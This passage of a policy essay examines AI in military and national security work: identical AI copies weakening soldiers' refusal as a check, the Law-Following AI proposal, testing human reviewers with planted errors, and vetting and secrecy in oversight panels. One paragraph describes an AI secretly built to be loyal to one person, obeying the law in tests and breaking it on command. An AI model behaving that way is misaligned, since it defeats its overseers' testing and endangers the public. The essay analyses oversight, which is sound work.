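The more people an order needs to obey it, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing replace the commanders, the copies will probably all make the same choice because they are identical. The chance that all 20 obey is then close to 90%.

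Real soldiers do not decide independently. They watch each other, fear punishment and often obey terrible orders. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese leadership replaced him, imprisoned him and sent the army in anyway. An army recruited mainly from one sect or region may also have little sympathy with the people it faces. And soldiers who can block a tyrant can also block an elected government's lawful orders, which civilian control is supposed to prevent. Soldiers' ability to refuse is a real but unreliable check, and it works best when many people from different parts of society have to agree.

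AI can reduce the number of people in a position to object to an operation long before it replaces any infantry. Kahn and colleagues report that US Army units using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Many of the 2,000 probably saw too little of any operation to object to it, but far fewer people now have a chance to notice that something is wrong. A commander who wanted only loyal staff would also find 20 much more easily than 2,000.

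### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposed replacement for this check is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. Under their proposal, agents would have legal duties but not the rights of people. The proposal matters most for agents that act for governments, because governments can do so much harm with them.

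Suppose a minister tells an agent that runs the ranking tool to raise the scores of journalists who have criticised him. A law-following agent would recognise that this is illegal and refuse, as a decent investigator might. The risk of losing a pension wouldn't deter it, and every copy would refuse, so the calculation about the 20 commanders would now favour the public.

The main objection is that this moves the judgement to whoever trains the agent. Few unlawful orders are as obvious as the minister's. If lawyers disagree about whether an agency needs a warrant to analyse records it already holds, somebody has to decide what the agent will treat as the law. If the developer decides, a private company gains a say over government operations, which is what Hegseth objected to in Anthropic's limits. If the agent must accept the opinions of the executive's lawyers, a president can get it to accept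 an order by obtaining a memo from them. Every copy of the agent will also share any mistake the trainers make, so none will object to it.

Supporters can answer that somebody trains soldiers too, and that military law expects soldiers to refuse only orders that are *manifestly* unlawful. An agent with the same narrow duty would leave disputed questions to courts and legislatures. Examiners can also test an agent on thousands of hypothetical orders before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a soldier, and a legislature could have the results published. Dangerous actions could require agreement among agents from separate developers, which would restore some of the independence that identical copies lack.

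These replies make the proposal much more attractive as a protection against blatant abuses than as a general substitute for human conscience. Tests could also miss an AI system that somebody had secretly built to be loyal to one person, a danger Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Such a system might obey the law in every test and break it when that person gave the order. Examiners would need to see how developers made the system, as well as how it answers.

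### Overseeing the institution

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that individual operators can do what policymakers ask of them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). He also thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it lets an agency justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its output. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system they could neither understand nor change.

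Green wants to make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. For the ranking tool, the agency could no longer just promise that investigators will use their judgement. It would have to test them on realistic files and show how often they caught the tool's mistakes.

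The military experiments suggest that his claim about people is too sweeping. West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, and Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human analysts. But his remedy doesn't depend on people being bad at oversight. An operator can't spend 20 minutes on each name if the schedule allows 20 seconds, and a cadet who learned to ask how well a system was tested needs someone to have tested it. Scheduling and testing are decisions for an institution, and they largely determine whether individual judgement is useful.

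Institutions have failings too. An agency that wants a tool may design an easy test, and a body that approves a system in peacetime will not be present when a commander shortens the reviews during an offensive. Someone also has to handle cases that no test anticipated, such as a funeral procession that resembles a military convoy. Green's argument is therefore stronger as a condition for relying on operators than as a reason to do without them. Officers may welcome outside scrutiny. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at US war colleges in 2023 and found that international oversight increased their trust in AI for strategic decisions, though he measured their attitudes and not how they would use AI.

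### What would settle the matter

Armed forces could measure whether their reviewers really decide, and the target-selection records described in the Senate committee's draft would supply some of the data. A log of every recommendation would show how often operators reject one. A low rejection rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking, so an agency also needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 names a tool recommends are wrong and reviewers reject only 10 names, at least 90 mistakes got through.

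Planted errors would test the reviewers more directly. Airport security services already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. An agency could add 50 invented names to a list of 1,000, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone can act on them. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50, their true detection rate would be about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment used wrong advice in much the same way, but the agency would be testing its own staff with their real tools and workload. Reviewers who know that some names are false also have a reason to stay alert. The planted names would have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, though, since anyone can reject an obvious error, such as a four-year-old listed as a militant.

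Published review times would show whether reviewers had time to do better. The agency should publish the whole range of times, because an average can mislead. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 names and three hours on each of the other 100, the average is about 18 minutes, even though nine names in ten got almost no attention. The agency could delay publication by some months so that an enemy would learn little from the figures.

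The three measures are most useful together. If reviewers caught most planted errors at the pace of a real campaign, critics would have to concede that a human in the loop can be a genuine safeguard. If they caught few errors in 20 seconds but most in 20 minutes, the remedy would be more staff or fewer targets. If they missed most errors even with plenty of time, the agency could no longer claim that its operators make the decision, and the people who chose the training data and the cut-off would have to answer for the results.

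## Can oversight be representative when the facts are secret?

Somebody outside the agency would have to check its planted-error results and review times, but much of what they would need to see is secret. To learn why the ranking tool flagged a man, a board member might have to read an informant's report or the transcript of an intercepted call. Governments normally show such material only to people with a security clearance, which they grant after a background check. If members of some groups fail the check more often than others, a board of people who passed won't mirror society.

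Members of Congress and US federal judges can see secrets without a clearance because of the office they hold. But their staff need one, and so would the members of most review boards and ethics panels.

### How vetting changes a panel

Suppose a country fills a 40-seat panel to oversee its national security AI by drawing lots among volunteers who have passed vetting. One group makes up 20% of both the population and the volunteers. Vetting clears 40% of the group's volunteers and 80% of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 volunteers, 80 of the group's 200 pass, along with 640 of the other 800. The group then makes up 80 of the 720 cleared volunteers, or 11%, and can expect an average of 4.4 seats instead of 8.

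A quota could reserve eight seats for the group, but the people in them might not share its opinions. Suppose 60% of the group think the agency should never score people who aren't already under suspicion. Vetting could filter out this view even if officers never ask about it, because people who hold it may be more likely to have relatives abroad or an old arrest at a protest. If only 30% of them pass, compared with 55% of the rest of the group, then 36 of the 120 volunteers who hold the view pass, along with 44 of the 80 other volunteers.

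The group's overall pass rate is still 40%, but only 45% of its cleared members hold the view. On average, 3.6 of the eight reserved seats would go to people who hold it, instead of 4.8. A panel that asked those eight members what their community thinks would often get the wrong answer.

Reserving 11 seats would raise the expected number to about five, but would overrepresent the group. Choosing members by opinion would be more direct, but a security agency would have to ask applicants about their politics and keep a record of the answers.

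### What the clearance figures show

The pass rates in this example are invented, and the largest official study found no such gap. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers working for the Pentagon, linked the clearance records of 976,858 US Navy and Marine Corps personnel, civilian staff and contractors to files recording their race and sex. About 420,000 of them were under review for a clearance between 2017 and 2019. The outcome was favourable for 93.6% of Black personnel and 93.5% of White personnel, and officials denied or revoked the clearances of about 0.5% of each group. Among service members, being born abroad or in a Muslim-majority country made no significant difference either.

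The study covers people the Navy had already recruited or hired, so it can't show who was put off or turned away earlier, and it didn't measure delays. Surprisingly, age, sex and type of job made almost no difference to the results, although a 20-year-old sailor and a 55-year-old civil servant presumably get into different kinds of trouble. A fault in linking the two sets of records could produce this pattern. Nothing in the study points to such a fault, but the possibility is another reason to repeat the work across the whole Pentagon, as Lo and colleagues recommend.

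Few other US figures exist. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) found that agencies record race when they hire people but not when they decide on clearances. According to Federal News Network's *Is the security clearance process biased?*, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said she didn't have enough data to tell whether the process treats neurodivergent people differently.

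Bloomberg Businessweek's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* analysed published Pentagon security clearance decisions on contractors whose family, finances or other links abroad had raised concern. From 2000 to 2009, applicants with ties to China lost 44% of these cases, the same as applicants with ties to other countries. From 2010 to October 2019, they lost 61%, while the rate for other countries fell to 34%. These were contested cases, so the rates for all applicants would be much lower.

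Ties to a friendly country can also be a problem for people seeking a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process* cites a lawyer's count in which applicants lost 29 of 47 disputes over links to Israel between 1996 and early 2006.

Officials mainly fear that a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant's relatives. A Pentagon research report cited by Bloomberg found that coercion wasn't a strong motivation in any of 141 US convictions for espionage and related crimes between 1980 and 2015. A defender of strict vetting could answer that it kept out the people most open to coercion. But it can also keep out the best linguists and regional experts, who are the people most likely to notice when a farmer's hoe has been mistaken for a rifle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence and Security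 Clearance Determinations* points out that these experts almost always have foreign ties.

Britain appears to publish no figures on national security vetting outcomes by nationality, ethnicity or foreign ties, and it withholds the totals too. The ICO, which regulates freedom of information, upheld the government's refusal to say how many people passed and failed in 2023, and why, in its *Decision notice* (2025). The government argued that the numbers would reveal its attitude to risk and help hostile states coach applicants. It also admitted it didn't know the outcome of some applications for Developed Vetting, the most thorough check, because departments don't always report back. The Cabinet Office (2026) refused a similar request in Parliament for the 2025 figures.

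The argument about coaching is a reasonable case for withholding the grounds of refusal, but a much weaker one for withholding pass rates by broad ethnic group. According to the National Audit Office, there have been about 17,900 Developed Vetting cases a year since 2018–19, so these rates would identify nobody. The Metropolitan Police disclosed that it refused 10.4% of its own vetting applications in the year to March 2025.

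Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2018) reported that vetting generally took much longer for applicants with family or links overseas, and suspected that some of them gave up. Staff told the committee that most vetting officers across the wider intelligence community were white, male and middle-aged. It couldn't verify these claims because nobody collected robust data. An internal government review had concluded that the main barrier was people's poor understanding of the process, not discrimination, and the committee asked to see the evidence.

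The nearest British figures by ethnicity are for police vetting, which is a different process. *Disproportionality within Vetting*, a presentation covering 12,244 applications, gives pass rates of 96% for White applicants, 87% for Black applicants and 84% for Asian applicants. The table shows how some of these rates would affect the 40-seat panel if they applied to a group making up 20% of volunteers.

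| Pass rates | Group | Everyone else | Share of cleared pool | Expected seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 80% | 11% | 4.4 |
| US contested cases: ties to China, ties to other countries | 39% | 66% | 13% | 5.1 |
| British police: Asian, White | 84% | 96% | 18% | 7.2 |
| US Navy: Black, White | 93.6% | 93.5% | 20% | 8.0 |

The hypothetical gap is therefore much larger than any in the ordinary vetting figures, and is close only to those in the contested cases about foreign ties. But pass rates leave out people who never apply. If everyone passed at the same rate but members of the group volunteered half as often as others, they would again make up 11% of the pool, so an agency could publish equal pass rates and still have an unrepresentative panel.

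### Jurors and cleared advocates

US criminal trials already let ordinary people judge cases that involve secrets. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides before the trial which classified facts the defence may use. The government can offer a summary or an agreed statement instead, if this leaves defendants with substantially the same ability to defend themselves. Jurors in these trials don't need a security clearance. At the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, jurors heard evidence about a secret operation to pass flawed nuclear plans to Iran.

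A citizens' panel could work similarly, with a judge deciding what it needs to know about the ranking tool. The panel would draw from the whole population, so vetting couldn't distort its membership.

But jurors see only what the judge allows, and they decide one case about past events. A panel that studied a live surveillance programme for two years would learn far more that an enemy could use. The act also pressures the government to disclose facts, because a judge can dismiss the charges if the government withholds one the defence needs. An oversight panel would need some equivalent, such as a rule that the agency can't use the tool until it has given the panel the facts.

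Another method, used in Britain since 1997, is the *special advocate*, a barrister with a security clearance. When a court hears secret evidence against someone, that person and their lawyers have to leave, but the special advocate stays to represent their interests. The advocate can challenge the evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it. Since 2015, the US court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue points the government might not raise.

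Special advocates generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent once they have seen the secret evidence. An advocate who saw that the ranking tool counts payments abroad against people couldn't ask the residents about those payments, and the residents wouldn't know to mention their grandparents. One special advocate, Ian Macdonald, resigned in 2004 because he thought the role gave false legitimacy to detaining people indefinitely without charge. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their advocate effectively.

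An advocate for a whole community could avoid part of this problem by spending several months there before opening any secret file. The advocate would then know about the grandparents. Advocates still need clearances, so vetting could limit the choice, but finding one suitable barrister is easier than filling 40 seats. Residents could choose the advocate from a list, which would give the advocate some authority to speak for them.

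### Invented cases and delayed publication

Another way is to show the public panel only realistic invented cases. The panel would turn its judgements on these cases into rules, and inspectors with security clearance would apply the rules to the real files. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments the health service should fund, did something similar from 2002. Its Citizens Council of 30 members of the public discussed questions such as whether a patient's age should count, and specialist committees took the council's views into account when they assessed particular drugs.

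For the ranking tool, the panel might set a limit of 20 innocent people for each extra threat, and forbid investigators to open a file based on religious donations alone. The inspectors would check the tool against both rules. Because they would not set the rules, their own opinions would matter less, so it would matter less that vetting had selected them.

The rules can only be as good as the cases the panel is given. Suppose the panel agreed to 20 because its briefing described a flag as taking ten minutes of an analyst's time. The inspectors then discover that the agency also sends each flagged name to a foreign government, which refuses those people entry. They can't tell the panel this, but they could be required to present a new invented case in which a flag leads to a travel ban.

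Members would also need much more preparation than for most subjects. Lomas and Ward found that in British surveys about intelligence, more than 10% of people regularly answer "don't know", and more than 30% do so on some more specific questions. The UK citizens' panel on data processing showed that people without clearance can discuss such matters sensibly after a briefing, but it set no rules for inspectors.

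Secret facts can also reach the public later. US agencies must automatically declassify most historical records after 25 years, with many exceptions, and since 2015 the government has had to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for release. Officials who expect publication have a reason to behave well, and historians can use the records to check what overseers said at the time.

Twenty-five years is far too long to wait with AI, because developers can replace a whole generation of models within a year or two. An agency could instead publish a tool's error rates after six months and its cut-off when the agency retires the tool. It would also have to keep the model and its logs, because declassifying documents decades later would not let anyone examine a deleted model. Even then, publication would not help someone who had already lost a job because of a mistaken flag.

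### Whether overseers come to share the agency's outlook

Overseers with security clearances rely on the agency they oversee for documents, briefings and sometimes office space, and critics worry that they will start to see the work as the agency does. Critics usually cite the US surveillance court, which rejected 11 of about 34,000 government applications between 1979 and 2012. But its presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months in 2013 changed substantially after the court asked questions. The low rejection rate may therefore reflect officials rewriting weak applications as well as judges being too trusting.

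In 2007, Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in extraordinary rendition, the secret American transfer of terrorism suspects. In 2018, with stronger legal powers to obtain documents, it reported 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones others proposed. It also found 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions for detainees after they knew or suspected mistreatment. The committee ended the later inquiry early because the government wouldn't let it question important witnesses. This record suggests that the committee's main problem in 2007 was missing information rather than sympathy for the agencies.

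Dependence on the agency they oversee doesn't always make overseers compliant. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee spent years reading CIA records in a building the agency provided, and CIA employees improperly searched the committee's computers during that work. The committee still published a scathing account of the agency's treatment of prisoners in 2014.

An overseer can come to agree with an agency without being captured by it. A sceptic who joins a board, reads the files and decides the lower cut-off is justified may have learned something the public doesn't know. To tell learning from capture, researchers would have to follow overseers for years and see whether they also became more lenient about cases where the agency was plainly wrong. There is very little public evidence of that kind. Until there is more, giving overseers a single fixed term and an independent budget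 is a precaution with few drawbacks.

### Opaque models and trade secrets

AI adds another barrier, because cleared people inside the agency may not understand the system either. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), explains that government lawyers can ask a human analyst why someone is on a list, but have more trouble finding out which factors determined a model's output. They also may not know whether its training data includes records collected without a required warrant, especially if a contractor trained it. Deeks thinks power will shift from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who choose what the system prioritises.

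Overseers could then receive honest answers that are wrong. Deeks points out that US intelligence officials had already misunderstood how some of the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and so misinformed the surveillance court. She expects such errors to become common with neural networks. A security clearance lets a board member see what the agency knows, but that helps little if the agency itself misunderstands the system.

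A supplier may also refuse to explain its product. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a commercial risk score when sentencing a man, although the developer treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Deeks notes that US freedom of information law doesn't apply to contractors. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the term "audit asymmetry" for cases where the operator can see how a model behaves only through the supplier's documents and interfaces.

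Wei and Shu propose that governments keep control of the software around a supplier's model, including logs of the model's version, its prompts and every human intervention. They didn't test the proposal. Such logs would show inspectors that a man's score doubled on the day the model was updated, but they wouldn't explain why it doubled.

Overseers can get around part of this secrecy by changing the files and running the software again. Suppose they take 1,000 files just above the cut-off, delete every payment abroad and have the tool rescore them. If 300 fall below the cut-off, overseers know that the payments made the difference for those 300 people, even without seeing the supplier's code. They could not test a human analyst as cleanly. The test can still miss things, because the language of a person's messages may carry much of the same information as the payments.

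A panel without clearances could run a similar test on invented people. It might describe a student who sends money to her grandparents, see her score, and then change one detail at a time. A terrorist who read the results could learn what to avoid, so the agency would have to limit the number of tests and delay publishing the results.

### A trial of cleared and uncleared panels

Researchers could find out how much clearance matters by giving the same declassified cases to different kinds of panel. The cases might be old surveillance requests, with names changed and outcomes hidden so that panelists can't judge with hindsight. They should include some in which the agency turned out to be wrong.

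The trial would need three kinds of panel:

- people with clearances, who see the full file;
- members of the public, who see the same file;
- members of the public, who see only a summary or an invented version.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether cleared people judge differently when everyone has the same facts. Comparing the last two would show what a panel loses when it can't see the real file. Researchers would record each member's opinion before and after discussion, each panel's questions and factual mistakes, and how many of the agency's errors it found. If the first group included both newly cleared people and long-serving overseers, the trial could also provide some evidence about capture.

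It would have to be fairly large. If the public panels approved 50% of requests and the cleared panels 70%, and each panel decided one case, researchers would need about 90 panels of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if every panel judged several cases. The agency shouldn't choose the cases, since it might leave out the most embarrassing ones. Old files won't contain the output of a modern model, but researchers could run a current tool on the declassified records and add its scores.

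If cleared and uncleared panels reached similar decisions on the full files, governments could rely on cleared overseers and worry less about whom vetting had excluded. If cleared and uncleared panels differed, but panels given summaries decided much as panels given the full files did, there would be a strong case for letting the public set the rules without seeing secrets. The hardest result would be if cleared people judged differently and summaries also changed the public's decisions. A government that still wanted representative oversight would then have to show real secrets to some people who hadn't passed vetting, as American courts already do with jurors.
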